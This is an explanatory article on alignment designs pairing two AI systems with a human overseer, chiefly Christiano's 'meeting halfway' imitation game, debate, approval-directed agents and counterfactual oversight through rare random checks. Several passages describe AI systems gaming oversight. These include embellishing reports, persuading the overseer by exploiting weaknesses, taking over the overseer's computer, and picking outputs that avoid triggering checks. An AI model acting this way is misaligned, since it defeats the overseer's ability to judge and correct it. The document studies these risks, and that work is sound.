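# Cooperative designs with two AI systems and a human overseer

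## The three roles and the game theory they require

Cooperative designs with two AI systems and a human overseer are proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Each proposal puts one person and two machine-learning systems into an interaction with fixed rules and lets all three adjust to one another. The designer wants their behaviour to eventually settle into something the person can accept. Learning systems change in whatever way raises their score, so the designer steers them mainly by deciding what earns each one points.

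The central case is "meeting halfway", a game that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in a post preserved as Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human does a task in a way that an AI can copy, one AI copies the human, and a second AI tries to tell the two apart. Christiano named the players Hugh, Arthur and Eva. The names overseer (or demonstrator), imitator and evaluator describe their functions and carry over more easily to other designs.

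| Role | Sees | Chooses | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer (Hugh), a person | The situation and the evaluator's way of judging, but not the imitator's output | How to do the task | No points; always does the task and, within that limit, tries to pass for the imitator |
| Imitator (Arthur), an AI | The situation, including information about what the users want | An output | +1 if the evaluator guesses wrong, −1 if it guesses right |
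| Evaluator (Eva), an AI | The situation and two unlabelled outputs | A guess at which output is whose | +1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong one |

The game rewards no one for doing the task well. The imitator gains only by passing for the overseer, so any quality in its work comes from the overseer's insistence on doing the job properly. The overseer's role is unusual because the game depends on the overseer looking for a way of working that the imitator can reproduce, rather than simply demonstrating the task.

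### Copying, and judging copies

Imitation learning means training a system from examples of someone else's behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, starts with the simplest kind, behaviour cloning. The designer records what a demonstrator observed and did, then adjusts the system until it gives the recorded actions a high probability in the recorded situations.

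The weakness appears when the system starts to act on its own. For example, a robot might grasp a cup slightly off-centre and then face a scene that no demonstration contains. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that accuracy drops in unfamiliar situations, so the next action is worse and leads to a situation that is even less familiar. A low error on the demonstrations therefore guarantees little about how the system performs when it runs. Even a perfect copy reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill.

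Interactive imitation learning deals with the drift by bringing the expert back to supply the right action in situations the learner itself reached. The human now responds to the machine, but only by supplying these corrections. With accommodation, the expert also does the task differently because the learner cannot manage the expert's usual way.

Imitation also needs a measure of how close a copy is to the real thing, which is hard to write down for an essay or a photograph. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed learning this measure by training two networks against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator receives real and fake samples and estimates the probability that each is real. The paper compares the networks to counterfeiters and police who improve by competing. In the ideal case, the fakes eventually match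 the real data so closely that the discriminator can do no better than give every sample a probability of one half.

The pair of networks is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The imitator corresponds to the generator and the evaluator to the discriminator, while the overseer replaces the real data. This replacement matters because an overseer can change how the work gets done, unlike a collection of photographs, which stays the same throughout training.

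Even with two networks, each network's score depends on the other's settings, which it cannot control, so training no longer means maximizing a single number. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes the arrangement as a game for this reason.

### Stable and acceptable are separate properties

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the two-player tables that follow, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

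A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each write a report for an overseer who tends to reward the more impressive report. Each system can write plainly or embellish.

| | B writes plainly | B embellishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes plainly** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A embellishes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

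If B writes plainly, A gets 3 by embellishing and 2 by not. If B embellishes, A gets 1 by embellishing and 0 by not. The same holds for B, so both embellish, and that is the only equilibrium. Each ends with 1 where each could have had 2, and the overseer has two reports that nobody should rely on. (Game theorists know these payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma.)

An outcome is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Such an outcome can still be bad, and the overseer, whose opinion matters most, is not a player in this table. The top-left cell shows the opposite problem. Two plain reports would suit everyone, but they are not an equilibrium because either system can gain by changing its strategy. A designer therefore needs more than a proof that a design reaches equilibrium. Meeting halfway is meant to make the outcome good as well, by having the overseer always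 do the task acceptably so that acceptable work is the thing to copy.

Training may also fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) observe that, outside special cases, the standard ways of training GANs guarantee at best a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve by making a small change, but a large change might still help. A local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a true one, so a system that has stopped changing may still not have reached a true equilibrium.

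### Pure conflict: mixed strategies and the minimax value

Some games have no equilibrium if every player must settle on one definite action. One example is a game between a forger, who has time to perfect either a banknote's paper or its ink, and an inspector, who has time to check only one of them.

| | Forger perfects paper | Forger perfects ink |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks paper** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
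| **Inspector checks ink** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Whatever pair of actions they choose, one of them would have preferred the other action. They can instead use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. If each of them tosses a fair coin, both expect a payoff of 0 and neither can gain by favoring one action. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players may use mixed strategies, a result that Oliehoek and colleagues credit to John Nash.

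The game is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. Zero-sum games have a value, which is easier to see in a slightly lopsided version of this game. In that version, the ink test misses half of all bad ink, so an inspector who checks bad ink wins and loses equally often and has an expected payoff of 0.

| | Forger perfects paper | Forger perfects ink |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks paper** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
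| **Inspector checks ink** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

An inspector who checks paper one time in three and ink two times in three expects −1/3 whatever the forger does. A forger who perfects the paper two times in three holds the inspector to −1/3 whatever the inspector does. The best that one side can guarantee is exactly the most that the other side can be forced to concede, and this common number is the minimax value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two always coincide in a finite two-player zero-sum game. (The inspector relies more heavily on the worse test, which looks odd until one notices that the forger has shifted effort towards the paper.)

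All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, and each player can use its strategy from any of them without loss. This makes the outcome of pure conflict unusually predictable, which is one attraction of having two AI systems compete.

### Shared payoffs, teams and first moves

The common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff, is at the other extreme. In one such game, an overseer and an imitator each choose a format for a document.

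| | Imitator learns prose | Imitator learns lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer writes prose** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Overseer writes lists** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two players share the same goals, but they still need to coordinate because they can get stuck in the worse outcome. Once both have settled on lists, whoever switches alone gets 0, so that outcome is also an equilibrium.

An adversarial team game combines the two extremes. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) defines a team as players who share one payoff function and face an adversary with the opposite payoff. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) gives an example in which two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 from the opponent if all three match. The entries below are the team's winnings.

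| Teammates' pennies | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads, heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **heads, tails** | 0 | 0 |
| **tails, heads** | 0 | 0 |
| **tails, tails** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both teammates always show heads and the opponent always shows tails. The team wins nothing, and neither teammate can help by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If each teammate tosses a separate fair coin, both coins land on heads a quarter of the time and on tails a quarter of the time, which guarantees the team 1/4. Farina proves that teammates who randomise independently cannot guarantee more. If they can agree in advance to follow one shared coin, they always match each other and guarantee 1/2.

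The doubling is the largest possible for a game of this size. Basilico and colleagues show that coordinated randomising can outperform independent randomising by at most a factor of *m* to the power *n* − 2, and that this bound can be reached. Here *n* is the number of players, including the adversary, and *m* is the number of actions open to each. With three players and two actions each, the bound is 2.

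In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano treats the overseer and the imitator as a team against the evaluator. This description does not fit exactly, because the overseer also rules out any strategy that fails at the task. He adds that in a game between two players, or two teams, it makes no essential difference which side moves first. This is true of two-player zero-sum games if the first mover may commit to a mixture, but it can fail for teams whose members randomize independently. In the pennies game, teammates who must fix independent strategies first can secure only 1/4, while teammates who know the opponent's mixture before they choose can always get at least 1/2. Sharing a coin removes this difference. Since the overseer acts without seeing the imitator's output, we cannot assume that the two share randomness in the meeting-halfway game.

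Outside zero-sum games, the order of moves matters even for two players. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the others respond to it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage of committing first with this game, in which the row player leads.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
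| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player does better with Up whichever column the other player chooses. The column player works this out and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down first, the column player's best reply becomes Right, and the row player gets 2. The row player does better still by committing to a mixture of 49 per cent Up and 51 per cent Down. The column player still prefers Right, and the row player expects 2.49. Announcing a plan without being bound to it would not work, because the row player would want to switch back to Up and the column player knows it. An overseer who fixes a judging rule before two AI systems train against it is in the same position as the row player who commits first, but only if the rule stays fixed.

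### Four ways to arrange the trio

The designs differ in who shares a payoff with whom.

| Arrangement | The human and the AI systems | The two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and compare | The overseer sides with the imitator against the evaluator | Compete by design |
| Inform a human judge | The judge's verdict sets the payoffs | Compete by design |
| Make answers checkable | Both systems should serve the human's interest in correct answers | Cooperate or compete, depending on the reward |
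| Assist with a shared goal | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Meeting halfway belongs to the first row. Its evaluator plays against the overseer without working against the overseer's interests, because the imitator's only incentive to produce human-like work is that the evaluator might otherwise tell it from a human's.

Debate is the best-known design in which AI systems inform a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, then a human decides who wins. The game is zero-sum between the debaters. The design depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) leaves open whether this holds where facts are hard to check, or where the debaters are better at persuasion than the judge is at resisting it. The human's position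 differs from the overseer's in meeting halfway. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recommends treating the judge as part of the rules and not as a player, since the judge determines the payoffs and does not compete for any.

In the third arrangement, one system writes its answers so that a second system and a human can verify them. Whether the two systems cooperate depends on the scoring. If the first system is rewarded whenever the checker accepts an answer, a wrongly accepted answer earns the same reward as a correct one, and the checker is an opponent. If the reward also requires the answer to be correct, both systems gain from clear and honest work. The designer can score correctness directly only on questions whose answers are already known.

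In the fourth arrangement, the two AI systems don't compete, and both have the human's goals or something close to them. If the goals are identical, this is the common-payoff game, and the remaining danger is that the players settle on the worse option even though they want the same thing, as in the table of prose and lists. If the goals are only close to the human's, the players' payoffs in each cell differ, and the question is how much they can differ before the assistants' best replies are no longer the ones the human would choose.

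## Why copying a human fails when the AI cannot do what the human does

Plain imitation would be simpler than meeting halfway, because the overseer would only have to do the task and the learner would copy them. Christiano explains why he doesn't think imitation is enough in a short post, *Against mimicry*. The post is about what he calls a copycat, an AI that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it.

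### What speaks for copying

The main merit of a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would in its place. Christiano thinks this protection is exceptionally simple and robust, and the designer does not have to list the possible catastrophes in advance.

Copying is also common. Christiano (2016) observed in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who label images, and translation systems copy human translators. Language models begin in much the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats learning to predict the next piece of a text as a special case of behaviour cloning.

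Some complaints about the copycat are weaker than they seem. A human who is bad at the task, for instance at steering a robot's joints by hand, can work with an AI that handles the basic motions while another AI learns to copy the pair. The copycat can also run a planning algorithm if that helps it predict which plan the human will follow, so predicting a human may be a less roundabout way to solve a problem than it seems.

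### The robot that learns to drop the blocks

Christiano's serious objection to copying a human is that humans and machines have different abilities. In his example, a human teaches a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks nearly identical to the human's failures.

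We would want this robot to stack slowly. But by many natural definitions of a good copy, it copies the human best by failing every time, because failing is the only thing they both do.

Christiano doesn't give distances, but his numbers are enough to calculate them. The table treats fast success, slow success and collapse as three outcomes, and assumes the robot's collapses look exactly like the human's. The last column adds a robot that fails as often as the human and otherwise stacks slowly.

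| Measure | Always fails | Always stacks slowly | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.855 bits | 1 bit | 0.95 bits |
| Best evaluator's accuracy | 97.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| KL divergence, human to robot | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| KL divergence, robot to human | 4.32 bits | infinite | infinite |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much we learn from one attempt about who made it. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether we see an attempt by the human or the robot. If the two behave alike, we learn nothing and the divergence is 0. If they never do the same thing, we can always tell who made the attempt and the divergence is 1 bit, which is all the information in a coin toss. Here, a slow success can only be the robot's. A collapse is probably the robot's too, but it could be the human's, so the divergence is 0.855 bits rather than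 1.

The accuracy figures are for an evaluator that sees one attempt from each player, as in meeting halfway. When the human stacks quickly, the evaluator cannot go wrong. In the 5 per cent of rounds where the human fails, the always-failing robot produces an identical collapse, so the evaluator has to guess and is right half the time. That gives 95 + 2.5 = 97.5 per cent. (A discriminator that sees only one attempt at a time would also score 97.5 per cent against the robot in the last column, so that test would at least not penalise the more useful robot.)

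The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on direction. From human to robot, it measures the extra surprise of a forecaster who expects the robot's behaviour and watches the human. This divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the human stacks fast and the forecaster considers that impossible. From robot to human, the forecaster expects the human's behaviour and watches the robot. The divergence is then infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, which the human never does. If the robot always makes the stack collapse, the divergence is only log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits, because the human's stack collapses with a probability of 0.05. Christiano's remark that failing minimises the KL divergence is therefore right for the direction from robot to human.

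If the AI cannot copy the human exactly, we can no longer promise that it will do nothing its user wouldn't do. Christiano adds that we shouldn't even want that promise here, since it would rule out stacking slowly and successfully, which the human never does. The robot's behavior depends on how it approximates a goal it cannot reach.

In a second example on Arbital, the human player in a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. The evaluator may learn to identify whoever collects a star as human. The AI then spends its effort chasing stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

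Some formal measures of imitation have the same feature. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) covers experts who use richer representations than the learner has. It measures the learner's shortfall by the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run, so reaching the same result by a different route counts as a failure.

### Remote control

The comparison may be unfair because the human is using human hands. Christiano suggests that the human operate the AI by remote control, so that the human's outputs have the same format as the AI's. If the robot's arm cannot stack blocks in 3 seconds, a person steering that arm can't either, so the demonstrations will show slow stacking. The person will still have information that the AI lacks, but Christiano expects the predictor to handle this by predicting the person's behaviour from whatever its own sensors supply.

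This solves the block problem if the arm is the only obstacle. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect others. Robots of the same make and model differ through wear and manufacturing flaws, so a robot may be unable to copy even a demonstration given by remote control. The AI may also lack information that the human has. Human drivers understand hand gestures at a junction, for example, and a self-driving car may not. Suppose the gesture means "go" in 60 per cent of cases and "wait" in the rest. A car that cannot read it can match the driver's overall record by going at random 60 per cent of the time, but it will then also go in about 60 per cent of the cases where the gesture means "wait".

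A learner can also fall short because training gets stuck in a local optimum, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call optimization error, or because it has seen too few demonstrations, which they call finite-sample error. Better search helps with the first, and more demonstrations help with the second. A third gap, misspecification error, arises when the model is too small. It remains for as long as the target is not realizable, meaning that the expert's behaviour lies outside the set of policies the learner can represent. Remote control gives the human and the robot the same body, but it does not fix a model that is too small.

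These shortfalls may not all lead to the perverse result in the block example. A robot with too little data might just stack badly. But the designer can no longer assume that copying the human more closely will improve the robot's performance. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there. Practising from the expert's positions helps such a robot little, and they prove that it helps to add positions that a good policy within the robot's abilities would reach.

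### A more forgiving distance

The measures in the table treat slow success as no closer to fast success than a collapse is. A Wasserstein metric would fix this because the designer sets the distance between each pair of outcomes. The metric is then the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one player's distribution of outcomes into the other's.

Suppose the distance between a fast success and a slow one is 1, and the distance between any success and a collapse is 10. The always-failing robot is then 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 away from the human. The robot that always stacks slowly is only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 away, so it now ranks as the better match, as common sense suggests. The closest robot, at 0.95, stacks slowly but drops the blocks 5 per cent of the time. Under this metric the robot still does best by copying the human's mistakes, but it no longer gains by failing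 every time.

For blocks, I think this objection succeeds. The difficulty is where the prices come from.

A frame-by-frame comparison of the two videos might well rate a quick collapse as more similar to a quick success than a slow success is, since the first two blocks are placed at the same speed in both quick attempts. The scores above work because they already encode the judgement that a standing tower matters more than speed. Nobody knows how to write such scores for essays or for answers to open questions.

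### Whether approximate prediction is enough

The AI researcher Michael Cohen sees less of a problem. He thinks a good approximation to ideal sequence prediction will learn to do as much of what the human does as it can. He sees the complaint that it should also solve the task as little more than a wish for safe and capable AI.

The block example fits that description, because failing is the only thing the human does that the robot can learn. Cohen has in mind the KL divergence from human to robot, which is infinite for every policy in the table. To break the tie, suppose that the robot manages a fast stack by luck one time in a thousand. The divergence is then 9.18 bits if it fails on all other attempts, and 9.40 bits if it fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. Always failing otherwise still gives the lower divergence, because stacking slowly moves probability from something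 the human sometimes does to something the human never does.

Cohen has also sketched a safeguard in which the system hands a decision to the human whenever it expects to learn much from the human's choice. The bound on the system's prediction error grows without limit as the probability the system assigns to the true model of the human approaches zero. If the system cannot represent the human at all, that probability is zero and the bound no longer limits the error.

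Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the learner can represent its target, the error of ordinary next-token prediction over a whole sequence need not grow with the sequence's length. Otherwise, the squared error can grow in proportion to length, even though a much better model was available to the learner. They also prove that other methods can come within a constant factor of the best available model, though the method they use to show this is computationally impractical. Even such a method would not help the robot in the block example, because the best available policy under their distance measure is again to fail every time.

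Cohen's case for imitation is stronger on safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. They trace one to David Krueger, who worries that a planner more capable than any human may be simpler to learn than human planning with all its limits. Cohen replies that the demonstrations would be strong evidence against such a model, since the humans in them never try to take over the world. Krueger answers that a neural network might learn to plan first and learn the human limits later, with a dangerous period in between. None of this conflicts with the block example, where the copy is harmless but useless.

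### Copying a human who has AI help

Larger models should narrow the gap between an imitator and a single person, but Christiano has said that when he wrote *Against mimicry* he mostly had in mind copying a human who works with AI assistants. Copying such a team is the standard answer to the worry that imitation can never exceed human ability. An AI learns to copy the human, the human uses copies of that AI to do better work, and a new AI learns to copy that work. Christiano calls repeating this process iterated distillation and amplification.

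Suppose the human splits a question among a hundred copies of the current AI, and each copy works on its part for as long as the new AI will have for the whole question. The new AI then has to match work that took a hundred times as much effort as it can spend. If it succeeds, the human can split questions among a hundred copies of the new AI, and the next model has to match that stronger team. Unless the models improve as fast as the team does, the team will eventually do things that no available model can reproduce. From then on, the result depends on how closeness to the team's work is measured, as in the example with the blocks.

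### Choosing what the human would approve of

Christiano falls back on maximisation, which he calls the only response that we really understand at the moment. *Approval-directed agents* describes one version, in which the AI estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the overseer would rate slow stacking at 8 out of 10 and a collapse at 0, the robot stacks slowly, and the overseer doesn't have to demonstrate how.

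Approval is only a proxy for good consequences, so a system that searches for the highest rating will find actions that the overseer rates highly but that have bad consequences. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* lists actions that the overseer misunderstands, arguments that persuade by exploiting human weaknesses and, at the extreme, a proposal that takes over the overseer's computer as soon as the overseer looks at it. A system that copies a human has no reason to look for any of these.

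Christiano still doesn't consider the weakness fatal. The overseer rates actions rather than outcomes, which leaves fewer ways to cheat. Other AI systems of similar strength can point out misunderstandings and raise objections, and slightly weaker ones can look for flaws in the rating process beforehand. The overseer can also try to withhold approval from internal reasoning steps that plan an attack. But most of these defences rely on other AI systems being helpful, and he says he would be more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

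The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes returned to the idea in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). He rejects iterated distillation and amplification but wants to keep the aim of approval direction, in which the human as they are now judges each plan, so a plan to brainwash the human scores badly. No person could check billions of plans, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the human. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute and the person disagree. He also notes that a faithful substitute knows only what the person knows, so it cannot judge a plan in a branch of physics that the person has never heard of. An approval-directed system therefore has to learn a model of the human as well, and errors in that model matter more when the system searches for the plan that scores highest.

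Christiano writes on Arbital that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits very powerful ones, which can reproduce what the user does. Real systems are likely to have uneven abilities, and may be able to manipulate a person well before they can imitate one. In *Imitation and justification*, he proposes that the human and the AI each give reasons for their actions, so that an evaluator can more easily notice inhuman behaviour. He expects this to keep most of the benefits of approval with little risk of the system gaming its instructions. However, imitating the human may still be harder than solving the problem, unless the human deliberately works in a way that the AI can copy.

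## How the three-player imitation game works

Christiano's answer to this problem is a game called meeting halfway. He presented it as an elaboration of GANs for tasks where producing good work is much harder than recognising it. In these tasks, the learner may never catch up with the person it copies unless that person makes some concessions. Christiano published the idea on Medium on 19 September 2015, according to the reference list in Taylor (2016), a research agenda for AI alignment.

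### What each player receives and produces

Christiano gives the example task of writing an explanatory document of a given quality and clarity. Nobody needs a formal test of quality, because the overseer only has to be able to write a good enough document. On Arbital, he assumes that one learning algorithm can learn to tell successful attempts from failures and that another can learn to do the task.

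In each round, the overseer and the imitator both attempt the task, and the evaluator receives the two results without names on them.

Using the request and whatever they can find out about how the evaluator judges, the overseer tries to write a document that meets the standard and that the evaluator will attribute to the imitator. Meeting the standard has to come first because the imitator may produce gibberish early in training, and the overseer could most easily pass for it by writing gibberish too. The evaluator could then no longer tell the two apart, and the game would settle on worthless work.

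The imitator also writes a document in response to the same request. It has no description of the standard and earns points only by passing for the overseer. The standard still affects it indirectly, because the overseer's documents are always good, and an evaluator that can recognise a bad document will not mistake it for one of the overseer's.

The evaluator guesses who wrote which document. To guess well, it has to learn what distinguishes the two authors, and the overseer can use what it has learned.

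Play continues until a player is stuck. The evaluator may be unable to tell the outputs apart, the overseer may find no acceptable way of working that looks like the imitator's, or the imitator may be unable to look like the overseer. The designer wants the evaluator to be the one who is stuck, which roughly requires that the overseer and the imitator can both do the task in the same way. If the systems can transfer what they learn between domains, each round can use a new domain. Otherwise, each domain needs its own training data.

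### Why the overseer has to understand the evaluator

A GAN's discriminator serves only to give the generator a training signal. The evaluator does this for the imitator, but it also has to show the overseer which of their own habits distinguish them from the imitator.

A verdict without an explanation doesn't help the overseer much. Suppose the overseer writes a two-page document and the evaluator correctly attributes it to them. The cause might be the vocabulary, the order of the argument, a joke in the second paragraph or the length of the sentences. The overseer knows that something has to change but not what, and may remove a good feature without fixing the problem.

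Christiano suggests several remedies. The evaluator could give fine-grained feedback, such as a new score after every edit, so that the overseer learns by trial and error. The designer could choose a transparent model for the evaluator. If the model adds up weighted features, with a weight of 4 for jokes and almost none for sentence length, the overseer can read the weights and cut the joke. Or the designer could train the evaluator to explain its judgements in words. If an explanation misdescribes what drives the guesses, the overseer would change the wrong thing but should notice the mistake from the next few guesses.

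The evaluator can also settle on its model before the overseer starts work. The overseer then only has to examine that model, rather than think about everything the evaluator might learn. This requires the evaluator to anticipate how the overseer will approach the task.

Christiano expects the overseer to rely heavily on AI assistants for difficult tasks. He sees no sharp distinction between help with understanding the evaluator and help with the rest of the work.

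### A run with the star

The video game in which only the human can collect a star shows how the players adjust to one another. The star and the evaluator's first rule come from Christiano's description on Arbital, but the scores, routes and percentages below are invented.

Suppose the task is to finish a level with at least 800 points. The overseer normally scores 1,000, of which 100 come from the star. The imitator can learn everything except how to reach the star, so it could score 900. To keep the percentages simple, the overseer in this example always collects the star at first, whereas the human in Christiano's version collects it only sometimes.

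| Stage | Overseer's game | Imitator's game | Evaluator's rule | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseer plays as usual | 1,000 points, star | 150 points, no star | A star means human | 100% |
| 2. Overseer leaves the star | 900 points, no star | 150 points, no star | A star means human | 50% |
| 3. Evaluator retrains | 900 points | 150 points | More points mean human | 100% |
| 4. Imitator retrains | 900 points | 900 points | More points mean human | 50% |
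| 5. Evaluator retrains | 900 points, over the bridge | 900 points, through the tunnel | The bridge means human | 100% |
| 6. Overseer changes route | 900 points, through the tunnel | 900 points, through the tunnel | The bridge means human | 50% |

When the evaluator is always right, it earns 1 per round and the imitator loses 1. When it is right half the time, both average 0.

At stage 1 the evaluator can identify the human every time from the star alone. The imitator spends its games jumping at the star and missing, and finishes with 150 points. A higher score would not help it, because the evaluator's rule ignores points.

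The overseer now has to discover the rule. Christiano suggests that they play the game and watch what makes the evaluator guess "human", use tools that reveal what the model has learned, or, if the model is a simple weighted sum, read the weights. Once the overseer knows about the star, they can solve the problem by no longer collecting it. They could also fool the evaluator by leaving the star and playing as badly as the imitator, but they would then score only 150 points and fail the task.

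After retraining, the evaluator relies on the next most obvious difference, the score. This gives the imitator its first incentive to score well, and its score rises to 900.

The evaluator's next rule depends on the route. This overseer loses nothing by switching to the tunnel, but Christiano expects the problem to be much harder in general. For example, people and AI systems may move through a game differently, and a person may struggle to follow a machine's path. He suggests the human could steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X" and leave the fine movements to the AI. Alternatively, gradient descent, a method that improves a solution by many small adjustments, could start from the human's path and search for a nearby path that fools the evaluator.

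After stage 6, the evaluator retrains once more and finds no signal it can use. The overseer has given up 100 points, and the imitator has gone from 150 points to 900, though it was never rewarded for points.

The result depends on how ambitious the overseer is. In the general description of the game, the overseer has to meet a fixed standard, but in Christiano's video-game example, the human tries to score as high as possible while looking like the AI. An overseer content with 820 points would have taught the imitator to score 820, because a score of 900 would have revealed it as the imitator.

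### Why the latest games are not enough

The table omits a problem with retraining the evaluator. Suppose the overseer uses the bridge and the tunnel equally often, and the imitator has lately used only the bridge. An evaluator trained on the imitator's latest games learns that the player who takes the bridge is the machine. The imitator then switches to the tunnel. In half the rounds, the overseer takes the bridge and the evaluator guesses wrong. In the other half, both players take the tunnel and the evaluator has to guess at random. It is right only 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random in every round. If it retrains on the latest games again, it learns the opposite rule, the imitator switches back, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

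To fix this, Christiano proposes training the evaluator against every strategy the imitator has used so far, weighted equally, and rewarding the evaluator for being less predictable. This is roughly the multiplicative weights method, which has strong guarantees in zero-sum games. In the example, the imitator's pooled games use each route half the time, as the overseer's do, so the evaluator can no longer use the route to tell them apart and is back at 50 per cent.

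More capable learners may need fewer rounds. An evaluator that could foresee the course of the game would not adopt the star rule, since the overseer would leave the star. A capable imitator could go straight to a 900-point game. Christiano thinks this matters for powerful systems, because human supervision becomes more expensive as systems do more work. He also observes that researchers already do something like this informally. When they train systems by imitation, they tend to pick tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy.

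### Using the imitator with rare checks

Each round of the game takes a person's time, so nobody could run it for every decision a deployed system makes. Christiano's solution is counterfactual oversight, which means training an AI to act as if a human check were about to happen, even though checks are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) describes a recommended grant of $50,000 for him to study systems shaped by what a human operator would have done if involved. The institute also funded his work on meeting halfway.

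*Human in the counterfactual loop* explains the basic version, in which the system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. It consults a person with a probability of, say, 0.001 per cent. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have answered and acts on the prediction. At that rate, a system that needs feedback 100,000 times a day would consult someone about once a day.

In the imitation game, a check works as follows.

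1. The imitator receives information about the situation, including what the users want, and outputs an action, *x*. Usually the system carries out *x* and moves on to the next decision.
2. Occasionally the whole system pauses before it carries out *x*. This happens either at random or because a separate, adversarial system suspects a mistake.
3. The overseer studies the situation without seeing *x*. The evaluator receives information about the situation too, also without *x*, and the overseer can question it to learn how it will judge. Other AI assistants may help.
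4. The overseer produces an action of their own, *x′*. It has to reflect what they want the imitator to do, and it should be likely to pass for the imitator's.
5. The evaluator receives *x* and *x′* and guesses which is which. As in training, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

Christiano doesn't say which action goes ahead after the guess. The natural choice is *x′*, since the overseer has vouched for it.

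Making checks rare need not change what the imitator should do. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the evaluator guesses correctly when the imitator outputs *x*. The imitator's expected payoff in a check is (1 − *q*(*x*)) − *q*(*x*), or 1 − 2*q*(*x*). If the chance of a check is *p*, the imitator's expected payoff per decision is *p*(1 − 2*q*(*x*)). When *p* is the same for every output, the same *x* maximizes this payoff at *p* = 0.00001 and at *p* = 1.

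Checks triggered by suspicion complicate this, because *p* then depends on *x*. Imagine two possible outputs:

| Output | Evaluator is right | Chance of a check | Payoff in a check | Total per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | −0.2 | −200 |
| B | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | −0.8 | −8 |

Output A looks more like the overseer's work than B does, but an imitator that maximises its total score would choose B, because B rarely arouses suspicion. Christiano avoids this by having the imitator maximise its expected payoff assuming that the check takes place. The imitator then compares −0.2 for A with −0.8 for B and chooses A. A designer could get much the same effect by counting only the random checks towards the imitator's score.

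The random checks must also be unpredictable. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano stresses that the system decides whether to check a case only after the learner has acted on it. If the learner cannot predict which cases will be checked, those cases cannot differ noticeably from the unchecked ones, and good behaviour in the checks should carry over to the rest. He thinks a less demanding method would be enough for most applications, but he wanted to know whether a robust solution exists for extreme cases.

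This guarantee is less reassuring about rare disasters. Random checks at 0.001 per cent catch about one failure in 100,000, so a serious failure could happen many times before anyone saw it. The adversarial system in step 2 could help if it picks out the right cases.

Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce the checks to zero. First, a person who steps in once a century may forget how to do the job. Christiano considers this a weak constraint, since one person could oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day. Second, the AI needs data about the person's judgement. A system that already understands people needs very little. It can infer from the remark "Please be careful with those boxes" that the speaker would object to a plan that drops the boxes. A weaker system may have to consult the overseer regularly.

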